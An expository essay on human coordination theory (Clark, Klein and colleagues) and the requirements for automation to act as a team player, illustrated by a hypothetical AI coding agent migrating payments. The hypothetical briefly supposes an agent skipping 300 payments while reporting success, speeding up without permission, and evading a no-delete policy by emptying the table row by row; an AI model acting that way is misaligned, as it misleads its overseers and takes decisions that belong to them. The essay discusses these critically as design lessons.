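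The main example is a convoy of two cars. Bob wants to drive home from a party but doesn't know the way. Alice does, and she is going somewhere near his home, so he can follow her. If she doesn't know he is behind her, she may drive too fast or run a red light and lose him. If she has agreed to lead, she slows down, pays more attention and passes up a shorter route that would be hard to follow. They also need to agree directly. Suppose a friend tells Alice about the plan and Bob isn't sure she accepted it. When she turns down several side streets, he may decide she is lost and go off on his own, while she circles back to look for him.

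The convoy example comes from research on artificial intelligence. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) used it to show that two drivers can each intend to do their part, know this about each other, and still fail. If Alice realises that she doesn't know where Bob lives, her intention to lead him there becomes pointless, and she can drop it and speed away without breaking any agreement. Even if neither driver drops out this way, both know that it could happen. So if Bob pulls over with engine trouble, Alice may conclude that he now knows the way and drive on.

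Levesque and colleagues looked for a definition of joint commitment that would keep the convoy together. They began with one person. She is committed to a goal if she believes it has not yet been achieved, wants it achieved, and continues to want this until she believes it has been achieved or never can be. She may also give it up if her reason for wanting it disappears. Extending this definition to a pair by treating them as one person and replacing belief with mutual belief fails when one of them learns something alone. If Alice discovers the goal is impossible, she drops it, although the pair were supposed to keep it until both of them knew.

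Their solution was to let each partner count on less. While the joint commitment lasts, Bob can rely on Alice to be in one of three states:

- she still wants to achieve the goal;
- she believes that they have achieved it, and wants both of them to know;
- she believes that they cannot achieve it, and wants both of them to know.

Levesque and colleagues proved that, under this definition, a partner who privately learns that the goal has been achieved or is hopeless becomes committed to making that known. This explains why a driver in a convoy cannot simply turn off when he recognises his own street. It also explains why Bob can sensibly keep following Alice when he has lost track of what she is doing, since she would tell him if he were wasting his time. The proof assumes that partners can always get a message through and never change their minds about what is impossible.

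Clark (2006) came to a similar view from psychology in *Social Actions, Social Commitments*. Someone who privately decides to have coffee at noon can change their mind without inconveniencing anyone. When two people agree to meet for coffee, each commits on condition that the other does, and Clark defines a joint commitment as the sum of these conditional commitments. If one of them doesn't turn up, they waste the other's time and spoil something that neither could do alone.

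### Coordinating without a common goal

Alice and Bob coordinate closely although each mainly wants to get to a different place. Earlier definitions of coordination, including one Klein published in 2001, referred to a common goal. Klein and colleagues dropped that condition because it excluded cases such as traffic. Drivers are strangers with different destinations and no shared plan, and usually nobody directs them. Yet they signal their turns, and they look away from the road for a moment because they trust the driver in front not to stop without warning. They do this for their own ends, mainly to arrive safely.

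Drivers can even suspend the agreement. Someone rushing a passenger to hospital may have good reason to break the rules of the road. He can switch on his hazard lights to warn other drivers that they can no longer predict him in the usual way.

Klein and colleagues cite Cohen and Levesque's *Teamwork* (1991) for the convoy, but Cohen and Levesque use traffic to make the opposite point. They deny that ordinary traffic involves teamwork, even though signs and rules coordinate the drivers, whereas a convoy acts more like a single agent with its own goals. Clark's definition of joint activity also mentions a common set of goals. The disagreement is partly about words, since Klein and colleagues agree that drivers are not a team. But traffic fits awkwardly with their own criteria, which require an intention to produce something together. Perhaps safe passage for everyone counts as a joint product,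 although few drivers would describe their journey that way. The example still shows that people with separate and sometimes competing aims can coordinate well if each accepts limits on how to pursue them.

### Mutual predictability

To coordinate, people have to be able to predict one another, share enough common ground and redirect one another when circumstances change. Klein and colleagues call the first requirement interpredictability, and others call it mutual predictability. For example, a nurse preparing for the next stage of an operation needs to predict what the surgeon will do next, and also estimate how long he will take, how skilled he is and how difficult the case is likely to be. Each party is also responsible for behaving predictably.

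A shared procedure helps people predict one another, partly because they can draw conclusions when something doesn't happen. If everyone on a ward knows that a nurse will call out when a patient's blood pressure drops, they can infer from her silence that it hasn't dropped. People also predict others by assuming that they see events the same way and will react the same way. This shortcut is reasonable in many settings, but Klein and colleagues think it is less powerful than imagining the situation from the other person's position.

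Clark described four devices people use to coordinate their actions. They can agree explicitly or follow a convention, such as a regulation or a professional custom. They can follow a precedent from earlier in the same activity, as when a surgical team has already settled how thoroughly to seal a blood vessel. The state of the work may also make the next step obvious, as when the surgeon exposes a particular piece of anatomy. Klein and colleagues expect long-established teams to rely mostly on this last device, which needs little talk. Drivers have no history together to supply precedents, so they depend heavily on conventions and signals.

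### Common ground

During an operation on a cerebral aneurysm, a patient's heart rate fell while the senior anaesthetist was out of the room. The resident treated the problem and paged him, but the heart then began to beat too fast. The senior anaesthetist returned, looked at the monitors and said, "Nice and tachycardic," meaning that the heartbeat was fast. The resident replied that this was better than "nice and bradycardic", or slow. From this, the senior anaesthetist learned that the problem had begun with a slow heartbeat, and the two could start looking for the cause.

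They could speak so briefly because they had common ground, meaning the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they shared. Klein and colleagues follow Clark in dividing common ground into three parts. One is what people bring with them, including general knowledge, the conventions of their trade and what they know of one another's training and habits. Clark (2025) adds in *Common Ground* that the source of this knowledge matters. Two paediatricians who have just met can assume they share what paediatricians know, but they would need joint experiences to have personal common ground as well.

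Another part is what has happened since the activity began, such as who took the lead and which options are gone for good. A surgeon cannot put back tissue he has cut out, and anyone who joins the team later needs to know that he removed it. The remaining part is the current state of the work, which partners can often see directly, as chess players see the board. But people looking at the same scene can wrongly believe they are interpreting it the same way.

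Partners can work together without knowing all the same things. Klein and colleagues thought the most important things for them to know were one another's roles, skills and goals, the routines the team can carry out, and each person's "stance", which includes tiredness, time pressure and competing priorities. Differences in background take effort to reconcile, but they may improve the work because partners have to compare their views of the problem.

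Shared knowledge is surprisingly hard to define. If Ken and Maggy agree to meet at the British Museum at noon, each must expect the meeting, each must know that the other expects it, each must know that the other knows this, and so on without end. Stopping after a few levels doesn't help much, because with *n* people and *k* levels the number of separate beliefs is *n* + *n*² + … + *n*ᵏ. For four levels, two people need 30 beliefs and a guide with nine tourists would need 11,110, and nobody reasons through all of these before going to a museum.

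In the chapter *Common ground*, Clark (1996) adopted a solution from the philosopher David Lewis. People rely on a shared basis, meaning a situation or event that shows each of them a fact and that the other is aware of the same situation. When Clark and his son look at a conch shell together on a beach, each can see that the shell is there and that the other is aware of the scene too. An explicit agreement between Ken and Maggy works the same way, so neither has to reason through the series.

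But people cannot directly check that the basis is shared. Clark imagines that he and his son both believe they have an understanding that he will be home at six. Each believes this because he left the other a note, but the son never read Clark's note and Clark never received his son's. They have the same time in mind only by luck, and if one note had said seven, neither would have noticed the difference until someone was late.

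People therefore have to keep working on their common ground. Klein and colleagues describe how teams prepare together and set up routines, add reminders and clarifications as they go, and tell members about changes they missed. Members also watch for signs of misunderstanding and repair any they find. Clark calls this work grounding when it happens in conversation. In one of his examples, a man stumbles over his words while asking a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She asks, "Have a car?", and answers only after he says yes. People continue until they understand each other well enough for their current purposes, so they check much more carefully when negotiating a contract than in small talk, where a nod is usually enough.

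Researchers who study cooperative work disagree about how well this account describes a real workplace. *Reconsidering Common Ground* reports difficulties in using it to analyse a recording of abdominal surgery performed with a camera. In *The Trouble with Common Ground*, Timothy Koschmann objects that Clark's model does not adequately explain how meaning emerges, step by step, for participants. *Reconsidering Clark's Theory in CSCW* replies that most such criticisms concern the parts of the theory about talk, and that the broader model of joint action is still useful. This reply defends the Basic Compact fairly well, but it is a weaker defence of the ideas that Klein and colleagues took directly from Clark's analysis of conversation, such as how people tell whether somebody has understood them.

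### Directability

Partners who can predict one another perfectly may still fail without directability, the ability to change one another's actions as conditions and priorities change. Sometimes a person notices that a partner is in difficulty and adapts without a word. The next runner in a relay, for instance, may see that a teammate is tiring and start more slowly to take the baton sooner. At other times, one partner signals the other to do something differently. Two people working in the same room are not coordinating if the way one does a task makes no difference to the other.

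The person in charge isn't always the right one to give directions. In a relay race, a coach who shouted exactly when to pass the baton would confuse the runners, who have to judge the moment from each other's movements while running at nearly full speed.

Being open to direction also carries a risk, which Clark discusses more fully than Klein and colleagues do. Anyone who enters a joint activity gives others partial control over what he does. A driver who pulls out into traffic lets other drivers make him brake, including a reckless one who cuts in front of him. He may not learn what the others are like until it is too late to back out.

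### Phases, signals and the ladder

Joint activity proceeds in phases, each with an entry, a body of action and an exit. Larger phases contain smaller ones. Writing a paper together, for example, includes making an outline, which includes collecting the sources. Some phases follow a strict script, as when a crime laboratory handles evidence. In others, such as designing a new product, the team works out most of the steps as it goes. The parties have to begin and end each phase together. Clark compares them to two porters carrying a passenger in a sedan chair, who will spill her into the street if one of them puts his end down early.

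Ending a phase of joint activity is often harder than starting one because each person needs evidence that the phase is over. Similarly, people want a lift button to light up when they press it, as evidence that the press worked. Two people on the telephone decide together to end the call. After they finish their last topic, one says something like "okay, right", the other agrees, they confirm when they will next meet, and they say goodbye before hanging up.

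Signals help only if someone notices them, and a badly timed signal can do harm. Air traffic controllers have contributed to accidents by asking pilots for information during a checklist, which led the pilots to skip critical steps. A person who signals therefore needs some idea of what the other person is doing and whether it is safe to interrupt.

Clark describes what has to happen to a signal as a ladder with four rungs. Suppose one researcher emails another about a paper they are writing:

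1. **Attending:** the recipient notices that the message has arrived. A computer fault could prevent even this.
2. **Perceiving:** he takes in what it contains. With hundreds of other messages to deal with, he may open it and never read the details.
3. **Understanding:** he grasps what his colleague means.
4. **Acting:** he does something about it, which may include saying how far he got, for example that he received the message but could not open the attachment.

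Evidence of success at one rung is also evidence of success at the rungs below it. If the recipient replies, "I'm free all tomorrow afternoon," his colleague can be fairly sure that he received, read and understood the request to talk. Inferring success at higher rungs is risky, because a sender who knows only that a message arrived has little evidence that anyone read it and even less that anyone understood it.

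### What coordination costs

All this signalling and checking takes time and effort that people could spend on the task. Klein and colleagues list four kinds of coordination cost. People wait for others to finish before they can start (synchronisation), and they put effort into handing work over (communication). After a change of plan, some continue in the old direction until somebody reaches them (redirection). When something goes wrong, the cause is harder to find because several people or parts may be involved (diagnosis).

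The time and effort needed to coordinate limit how many people can usefully share a task. Four runners typically share a 400-metre relay. Twenty-four would be fresher, but they would lose more time passing the baton than they gained. Similarly, people in a large group conversation may wait so long to speak that they forget what they wanted to say.

Effective teams try to build common ground before a busy period because this reduces the effort of coordinating later. A team can also save effort by signalling less, but coordination is then more likely to break down. Klein and colleagues describe this trade-off but don't measure the effort involved, so a team can't use their account to determine how much coordination is enough.

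### When silence looks like knowledge

Klein and colleagues think that some loss of common ground is inevitable, however careful people are. Partners see different data, work under different pressures and interpret events differently as a situation changes. Often they lose track of who knows what. One form of this confusion appeared so often in the incidents they examined that they named it the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. It has four steps:

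1. Party A believes that party B knows something.
2. B doesn't know it, and doesn't know that he is supposed to.
3. B therefore doesn't ask about it.
4. A takes the absence of a question as confirmation that B knows.

The mistake then tends to grow. A interprets whatever B says and does next as if B had the information, and explains away anything that doesn't fit. Eventually something happens that A cannot explain, and he may wonder whether B is stupid or crazy.

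A flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami shows how this can happen among competent people. After take-off, the airline's dispatcher saw a line of thunderstorms ahead and proposed a new route. The captain agreed, and the air traffic control centre handling the flight approved it. The dispatcher considered the matter settled and turned to the roughly thirty other aircraft he or she was responsible for. But when the flight passed to the next control centre, the controllers rejected the new route and put the aircraft back on the original one.

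The captain accepted because he assumed the new centre knew about the storms (step 1). The centre lacked complete weather data for that area, and its controllers were concentrating on north–south traffic along Florida's east coast, so they had no reason to think they were missing anything (step 2). They did not ask why the route had been changed (step 3), and nothing they said led the captain to question his assumption (step 4). The dispatcher could have explained the change, but nobody told him that the new centre had reopened the decision.

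The original route trapped the aircraft south of the storms. The crew circled while they waited for a gap, began to run low on fuel and finally flew through the weather to land at Miami, the only usable airfield in the area. Everyone had wanted to avoid this outcome, and the dispatcher had planned the new route to prevent it.

Silence misled the captain, and so did the controllers' rejection of the new route, because a response normally shows that someone has understood a message. The controllers had understood the route but not the reason for it. The ladder is therefore less reliable than it looks, because a person can reach the top rung after understanding only part of the message. If either side had asked about the weather, they would probably have discovered the mistake.

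Asking doesn't always work, though. In a flight simulator, researchers gave an airline crew a fuel leak in one wing. The captain suspected a faulty gauge, but he knew that a real leak would make that wing lighter and the aircraft harder to handle. He asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer said no, and the crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel. The first officer had been struggling to keep the aircraft level, but he answered honestly, because he was succeeding and assumed that the others already knew about the leak.

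Klein and colleagues doubt that having people report back what they have understood is much of a safeguard, because of a mishap in Klein's office. Klein had asked an assistant to send a colleague his "presentation" from a conference in Scotland so that the colleague could give the same talk in Vienna. She sent the slides but not the handouts for an exercise, which Klein considered part of the presentation. She would have reported exactly what she sent only if she had been unsure what he meant, and then she would have asked. Klein and colleagues conclude that he should have explained his purpose, that the audience in Vienna should get the same programme. On the Miami flight, too, the reason for the new route would have been more useful to the second control centre than the route alone.

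### Leaving without saying so

People often have good reasons to abandon a joint activity, and the Basic Compact allows them to if they tell their partners. When someone leaves without telling the others, they continue to rely on an agreement that he considers void. Klein and colleagues treat this as a form of the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. He may believe that his departure is obvious, while his partners take his silence to mean that he is still with them.

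People can find it hard to leave joint work openly. Clark argues that their commitments to one another accumulate as they work, so refusing the next step lets a partner down on everything that depends on it. He illustrates this with Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give increasingly severe electric shocks to another man, who was secretly working with Milgram. In one version, 62 per cent continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Clark points out that many volunteers tried to negotiate an end to the session, but the experimenter wouldn't agree to one. When the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone, only 20 per cent went to the maximum, compared with 65 per cent in the standard version. Clark suggests that there was less negotiation by telephone, though it may also be easier to disobey someone who isn't in the room.

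How soon people notice that a partner has stopped cooperating without saying so depends on how closely their actions are linked. A relay runner who doesn't take the baton has plainly stopped taking part. In American football, the centre hands the ball to the quarterback at the start of each play, so either would notice at once if the other failed to do his part. The two offensive tackles, who block at opposite ends of the line, depend on each other much less, so one could let the other down for longer before anyone noticed. On the road, tailgating or cutting in shows that a driver has stopped cooperating. It is harder to confirm that a driver is still cooperating, because the only evidence is that nothing unusual has happened.

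## What must a machine do to be a team player?

Christoffersen and Woods thought that many systems of people and automation work acceptably only because people are resourceful enough to make up for machines that communicate little and cooperate badly. A pilot might, for example, make a habit of checking the altitude limits after every change of runway. Accident reports rarely mention this extra work because it usually succeeds. Christoffersen and Woods thought people deserved more credit than they got from investigators, who have traditionally looked for a human error when a crew and its automation fail together.

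Christoffersen and Woods asked designers to build two properties into automation from the beginning. Observability means that users can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next, in relation to the state of the process it controls. The crew of an icing aircraft, for example, needs to see how much correction the autopilot is applying compared with the most it can apply, not just a light showing that it is on. Directability means that users can redirect the automation fluently when they see a need to. An off switch alone isn't enough, because a user who can only stop the automation must then do the whole job by hand at short notice.

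In the same year, Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argued that designers should stop asking who does what and ask how people and automation can "get along together". Klein and Woods gave a fuller answer in 2004, with Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Paul Feltovich, in a short article for the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. It lists ten challenges for anyone who wants to make automation a team player. Four of the five also wrote the chapter on joint activity by Klein and colleagues, which covers most of the same matter under six headings:

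| Heading in the chapter | Challenges in the article |
|---|---|
| Basic Compact | 1. Enter into a Basic Compact |
| No separate heading | 2. Model partners adequately |
| Interpredictability | 3. Be predictable<br>4. Be directable<br>5. Reveal status and intentions<br>6. Interpret signals |
| Goal negotiation | 7. Negotiate goals<br>8. Plan collaboratively |
| Coordination phases | No separate challenge |
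| Attention management | 9. Help to manage attention |
| Cost control | 10. Help to control coordination costs |

Klein and colleagues drew these requirements from accidents, field observations and their analysis of human teamwork. They did not compare machines with and without each ability, so the lists cannot show which requirements matter most.

A hypothetical case shows what each one involves. Suppose an online shop records the amount of every payment but not the currency, and is about to start selling abroad. An engineer asks an AI coding agent, a program that writes and runs software, to move 40 million payments into a new table that includes the currency. Customers keep buying while the agent works. The agent copies the payments in 8,000 batches of 5,000. If it copies too fast, the database slows down and customers have to wait at the checkout. When it finishes, it will switch the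 shop to the new table and delete the old one.

### Joining the work

According to Klein and colleagues, a machine that enters into a Basic Compact should understand and accept the joint goals and its own role, help maintain common ground, and signal if it is unable or unwilling to participate fully. It should also understand when its partners signal the same thing.

Suppose the agent finds 300 old payments that it cannot convert. The Compact requires it to report them before it asks for permission to delete the old table. If it instead skips them, copies the rest and reports success, the engineer will take the absence of a warning as evidence that every payment is safe, and may approve deleting the only copy of those 300.

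Software researchers had already solved part of this problem. Some programs that work together follow the convoy example's rule that a partner who can no longer take part must tell the others, so programmers have less need to write a special procedure for every possible kind of failure.

The rule is harder to apply with people, because the machine has to recognise that it is failing at what they want. Klein and colleagues gave the example of an online route planner. It can find the fastest or shortest route, but a traveller may want the least confusing one, which depends on what she knows of the area and which landmarks she would recognise. The planner does not represent that goal, so it cannot warn her that it has failed to meet it. Similarly, skipping 300 payments counts as success if the agent's goal is to finish the copy without a crash, but as failure if the goal is that every customer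 can still get a refund.

An agent therefore needs an adequate model of its partners' intentions and actions (challenge 2). It should be able to tell whether they are in trouble, whether they are following a standard path, what has blocked them and how they have adapted to a disruption. Suppose the engineer looks up the same customer's payment four times in five minutes. An agent with a good model of her would infer that something about the payment looks wrong, and would show her how it had copied the payment. An agent without such a model would answer the four queries separately and continue at full speed.

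The evidence for such a model is mostly indirect. Four queries might mean that the engineer suspects an error or is showing a new colleague how the system works. A human partner would often know which, or could find out with a glance or a brief question.

### Predictable and open to direction

An agent must be reasonably predictable and able to predict its partners (challenge 3). Klein and colleagues write that it should act "neither capriciously nor unobservably". If the coding agent copies the payments in date order at a steady speed, the engineer can go to lunch knowing roughly how far along it will be when she returns. The agent also needs to foresee that she will run the day's refunds at five o'clock, and leave the database free for them.

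If she approves ten batches without comment, and the agent then stops asking and doubles the size of the next one, it has become unpredictable. Both changes may be sensible inferences from her behaviour, but she can no longer rely on what the agent will do when she makes her own plans. Klein and colleagues thought this problem would grow with a machine's abilities. People quickly hand tasks to a simple mechanism whose workings they can see, but are reluctant to trust a complex agent in the same way. The intelligence and autonomy that let it handle unusual situations also make its next action harder to predict.

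Directability (challenge 4) limits the damage when prediction fails. The engineer should be able to tell the agent to pause after the current batch, copy at half speed or leave the refunds until tomorrow, and the agent should carry on correctly. If she can only kill the program, it may stop mid-batch, and she must then work out which payments are in both tables before anyone can continue.

Redirection is difficult because the steps of a task depend on one another. Even a small change, such as postponing the refunds, requires the agent to postpone the final deletion too, because the old table will still hold the only record of them. In the runway episode, the flight computer accepted the pilot's change but mishandled its consequences.

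### Limits from outside

The main engineering remedy that Klein and colleagues described was policies, which are rules that regulate what an agent does without changing its code. A mechanism outside the agent enforces them. In the payments case, a separate program might stand between the agent and the database. If the agent tried to delete the old table, this program would refuse the command because the rules require the engineer's approval for deletion. Another rule might limit the agent to 20 batches a minute, at which rate the whole copy would take 6 hours and 40 minutes.

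Policies let people set an agent's limits according to how competent they judge it to be in a particular situation. An engineer who trusts the agent to copy but not to delete can write a policy with those permissions, and can tighten it at once if the agent performs badly. Enforcement doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, so a faulty agent cannot exempt itself. Klein and colleagues add that a malicious agent cannot do so either.

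Policies also make an agent more predictable without making it simpler. The engineer may not know how the agent will handle a slow batch, but she knows it won't delete the table. Klein and colleagues described this as putting explicit bounds on the agent's "wiggle room".

However, a policy only makes the actions it covers predictable. A rule against deleting the table may not stop the agent from emptying it one payment at a time. Rules also rely on guesses about future circumstances, as the designers' rule about runway changes did. A speed limit on the copy, meant to protect customers in the afternoon, could leave it still running during an evening sale, when a slow checkout would do more harm.

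Klein and colleagues suggested that policies could also govern communication by requiring an agent to keep people informed of its state and intentions. Such a rule would be useful, but it is easier to make an agent send a message than to ensure that anyone understands it.

### Showing and reading signals

Agents must make their targets, abilities, intentions and next actions obvious to the people who work with them (challenge 5). Klein and colleagues acknowledged that this contradicts the common design advice that good automation should be barely noticeable. People can often predict what a colleague will do by assuming that he thinks as they do, but this seldom works with a machine, so the machine has to provide information that a human colleague could leave unsaid.

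*Principles of Collaborative Automation* (2019), an essay by a software practitioner, describes a display that does part of this job. When a programmer submits a change, the software lists all the steps it has selected and turns each one green as that step finishes. People can click on a step to read its detailed record. In the payments case, such a list would show the engineer that a deletion was planned, hours before the agent reached it.

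A list of green steps would still not show how close the agent is to its limits. Suppose the database gradually slows down, and the agent protects the checkout by copying smaller and smaller batches. Every finished step turns green, just as an autopilot keeps the wings of an icing aircraft level. To reveal its status, the agent would have to show that it is working at a quarter of its normal speed and has almost reached the smallest batch it can use. As with the autopilot, this is hard to design because the agent is in difficulty but has not yet failed at anything.

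Agents must also interpret people's signals (challenge 6), including pauses, a sudden increase in pace and changes to a shared display. Suppose the engineer writes "hang on" in the team's chat because a colleague has just announced a sale at noon. A good partner would finish the current batch, hold the next one and ask whether she wants to wait until the sale is over. An agent that responds only to a formal stop command would keep copying.

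In 2004 few agents could really understand such signals. Some researchers hoped to get around this with physiological sensors that would let a machine estimate a person's mental state and adjust its behaviour in real time. Woods and Charles Billings, who wrote a well-known book on aviation automation, were sceptical of this line of research. A sensor may detect that the engineer is under stress but not whether the cause is the agent, the sale or a phone call from home, and the right response is different in each case.

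### Goals and plans that can change

When circumstances change, team members may have to renegotiate their goals. An agent must be able to take part (challenge 7) by making its current and possible goals known, so that the right people can join the discussion. Klein and colleagues also wanted the agent to help people anticipate the consequences of a change. They cited research by Olson and Sarter on flight computers, which can hide the effects a pilot's decision will have later in the flight, so that those effects come as a surprise.

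Suppose the shop moves its foreign launch up to noon, but the copy will take until four. A capable agent would report that it can't finish in time at its current speed and offer alternatives. It could copy faster, which would slow the checkout, or copy this year's payments first and the rest overnight. The engineer might then consult the finance department, which may need the older payments sooner than she thinks. An agent that can't negotiate will either keep going at the same speed or speed up without asking, and either way it makes a business decision that belongs to other people.

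To negotiate, an agent has to represent its goals in a form it can reason about and modify. Most planning software of the time took a set of goals as given and produced a plan, as if one complete plan could cover every situation. Klein and colleagues wanted planning technology to support collaboration instead (challenge 8). People and machines would work out the problem, the plan and its execution a little at a time, and treat all of them as provisional.

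One example is the collaboration management agent, a program by James Allen and George Ferguson for teams of people and robots. It assembles an overall picture of the plan from whatever reports are available and looks for failures that are becoming more likely. When someone proposes a change, it checks whether the change would work. It can also organise replanning, reassign tasks and adapt the form of its messages to the recipient, since most software can't use a diagram that would help a person.

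Changing a plan during the work is harder than making one beforehand, because the participants have completed different amounts of it. Suppose the agent has copied 5,000 of the 8,000 batches when the engineer discovers that it has been recording refunds as payments. The agent needs to correct the refunds in the finished batches, change its method for the remaining 3,000 and let her check a sample. An agent that can only generate a fresh plan might start again from an empty table. If it only applied the new method to the remaining batches, the refunds in the first 5,000 would stay wrong.

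Klein and colleagues did not think designers could add this ability at the end, because every element of the system would have to allow for give-and-take. Otherwise, a planner that accepts changes may depend on a copying program that cannot go back over finished work.

In discussing the phases of coordination, Klein and colleagues complained that agents were sometimes lax about reporting that they had finished or abandoned a task. The coding agent should not start deleting just because it has no more batches to copy. It could first show the engineer that both tables have the same number of payments and the same total value.

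They expected such handovers to become harder as agents worked longer with only occasional supervision. A person might have to help with a problem after hours or days of doing something else. An engineer who returns in the morning to find an agent stopped at batch 6,200 needs to know why it stopped and what it changed overnight. A complete record of its actions would contain the answers but might take her all morning to read.

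### Attention and its price

In their account of teamwork between people and machines, Johnson and Vera (2019) treat the ability to share information or ask for help as a skill, and deciding when to do so, and what to share, as strategy. The ninth challenge, to help manage attention, mostly concerns strategy. People working with an agent that reports nothing have to discover changes themselves, but if it reports everything, they have to find the important changes among trivial ones.

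Showing everyone the same information doesn't solve this problem. The US Department of Defense tried to give command posts a "common operating picture", a single map display of everything on the battlefield. During one army exercise, a critical event appeared on the display, and the brigade commander could not tell whether a member of his staff had seen it. He had to radio the man and point it out, a job that would normally fall to an aide. The shared display had removed the feedback he would have used to tell whether his staff had seen the event.

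People try to judge whether it is a good moment before they interrupt someone. At NASA's mission control in Houston, flight controllers talked over audio channels called voice loops. A controller who needed a colleague on another team would first listen in on that colleague's loop to judge how busy she was and how serious her problem sounded. This reduced unnecessary interruptions. A study of an emergency call centre found that people had to see what a colleague was doing to judge whether they could interrupt.

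The engineer's agent should therefore weigh the urgency of its news against what she is doing. It should interrupt her if it sees a sign that customers are being charged twice, but it can hold a misspelt label in the new table until she has a free moment. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a blog post about an AI company's study of its own staff, reports that an engineer there complained that coding agents raise trivial and serious problems with the same urgency.

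All these signals take time, and the tenth challenge is for every member of a team to help keep that time down. Klein and colleagues give most of this work to the machine, which should adapt to people's needs instead of making them adapt to it. Good interface design helps, but small delays add up. A request for a receipt may take the sender and the recipient of an email five or ten seconds each. If the coding agent asked the engineer to approve every batch and each approval took ten seconds, she would spend more than 22 hours on approvals. She might do better to check the first few batches closely and then approve only exceptions and the final deletion.

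Coordination takes the most effort when something has already gone wrong. *Managing the Hidden Costs of Coordination* (Maguire, 2019) describes the first minutes of a failure in a software service with more than 77,000 users. In less than seven minutes, the responders proposed eight explanations and investigated and discarded five. Within ten minutes, they had also contacted 4,700 users through a community channel, asked three other services for support and organised a team of ten. An agent that joined such an effort would have to keep track of which explanations people had ruled out, without making them stop to explain.

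Even a machine that takes less effort to coordinate with may not leave people with more time. One reason is the "law of stretched systems", which Woods (2002) described in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*. Organisations under pressure tend to use any improvement to demand more work at a faster pace. If the engineer needs only an hour a day to supervise the agent, her employer may give her six more agents. Each might need little supervision, but together they could take up her whole day.

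### When the requirements conflict

Progress on one challenge can set back another, so a designer may not be able to meet them one at a time. Klein and colleagues recognised this most clearly with adaptation. An agent that adjusts to its partner should be easier to work with, but every adjustment makes it less predictable. People may then become reluctant to adapt their own behaviour for fear of causing confusion.

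Suppose the agent notices that the engineer usually speeds up the copy in the morning, and starts doing this itself. Meanwhile, she has noticed that the agent used to copy slowly in the morning, and has moved her heavy database work to that time. Each has adapted sensibly to the other's earlier behaviour, but the checkout slows down as a result. The agent could announce each adjustment in advance, but then she would have more messages to read.

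The same difficulty affects policies that adjust automatically to circumstances, an approach researchers call adjustable autonomy. If the speed limit rises whenever the agent has had an hour without errors, the engineer has to predict both the agent and the limit. Klein and colleagues pointed out that the program that adjusts the limits will also have limited competence, so it creates the same problem again.

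It is hard to set an alarm that reveals trouble without interrupting people for nothing. Suppose a batch normally takes two seconds, and the engineer sets an alarm for any batch that takes more than ten. Every night, a routine backup slows the batches to twelve seconds and sets off the alarm needlessly. At noon, a six-second batch would mean that customers are waiting, but it wouldn't set off the alarm. Raising the threshold would stop the false alarms at night but make the alarm even less useful by day, and lowering it would do the reverse. Separate thresholds for day and night would help with this pattern, but not with one that nobody has foreseen.

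Sarter and her colleagues found a partial solution for cockpits. They signalled automation activity by touch, for example with vibration, instead of another light or sound. The signal did not disrupt pilots' other tasks, and pilots could stay aware of the automation in the background, attending to it only when a change seemed unusual for the situation. Klein and colleagues counted this as a success. It avoids the threshold problem because the pilot, who knows the situation, decides what is unusual. However, it suits a pilot who is present throughout the flight better than an engineer who may be in a meeting.

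Another approach is to calculate whether a message is worth the interruption. Klein and colleagues cited the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, who used expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. In a simplified version, let *p* be the probability that waiting will cause harm, *L* the time needed to repair the harm and *c* the time lost to an interruption. The agent should interrupt if *pL* > *c*.

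Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that leaving the 300 unconverted payments until the evening will cause eight hours of repairs. Waiting then adds an expected 0.05 × 480 = 24 minutes of repair work. The agent should speak up now if interrupting the engineer would take ten minutes of her time, but wait if she is dealing with a failure elsewhere and an interruption would set her back an hour.

The calculation makes the conflict explicit, but the agent still has to estimate the three quantities. How disruptive an interruption is depends on what the engineer is doing, so the agent needs a model of her and a way to observe her work. It may also misjudge how serious its news is.

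### Can a machine be a full partner?

The founders of the field doubted that machines could meet all these requirements. In an argument Bade quotes, Hollnagel and Woods opposed interfaces that adapt to their users. They saw communication as a form of control. Controlling something well requires a good model of it, and they thought machines were poor models of their users. They therefore expected adaptation to fail as a general remedy.

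They conceded that adaptation might work in narrow, well-understood tasks. Elsewhere, they thought it would at best force people to behave as the designer had anticipated. The engineer might learn, for example, to phrase her requests so that the agent classified them correctly, and stop making requests that it tended to misclassify.

Language models have weakened this argument, but a model may contain a lot of information about engineers in general and still lack information about what this engineer has noticed today or what is worrying her. Human colleagues also have to find this out by watching and asking, so how well a machine can adapt depends partly on what it can observe.

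Billings and Woods made the broader claim that people and machines differ so much in their ability to coordinate that teams containing both will always be difficult to design. In his 2002 paper, Woods summarised the difference by describing artificial agents as literal-minded and disconnected from the world, and people as sensitive to context and having a stake in what happens. He called this "Norbert's Contrast", after Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics.

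According to Woods, these differences can change. People and computers start from opposite points and tend to fall back towards them unless someone outside the system keeps working to prevent it. In the payments case, a team might teach the agent how the shop handles refunds. If the shop later changed its practice and nobody told the agent, it would keep following the old instructions literally.

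Norbert's Contrast combines two differences between people and machines, and one could change without the other. Better language understanding can make a machine less literal-minded without giving it a stake in the outcome. If payments disappear, the engineer will have to face the customers and may lose her job. This plausibly makes her more careful and more willing to speak up, but Woods offered the contrast as a synthesis of field studies and did not test the effect of having a stake.

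William Clancey, who studied how software could assist scientists in the field, thought "teamwork" and "collaboration" were the wrong words for machines. He preferred to call agents "assistants" because he believed true collaboration requires a kind of consciousness that lets a participant have a personal project and not just a task. Klein and colleagues were sympathetic, but kept the vocabulary of teamwork because it might help designers prevent surprises. They also warned against copying human teams too closely, just as an aircraft designer need not imitate a bird's flapping wings.

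Klein and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into the kind of Basic Compact that people make. At most, they imagined that future agents might join a team as a young child or a novice does. Such a partner takes words literally, anticipates poorly and misses nuance, so its human partners have to compensate. They compared automated help to a five-year-old's help with the dishes, which may leave the adult with just as much work, except that the work is now watching the child.

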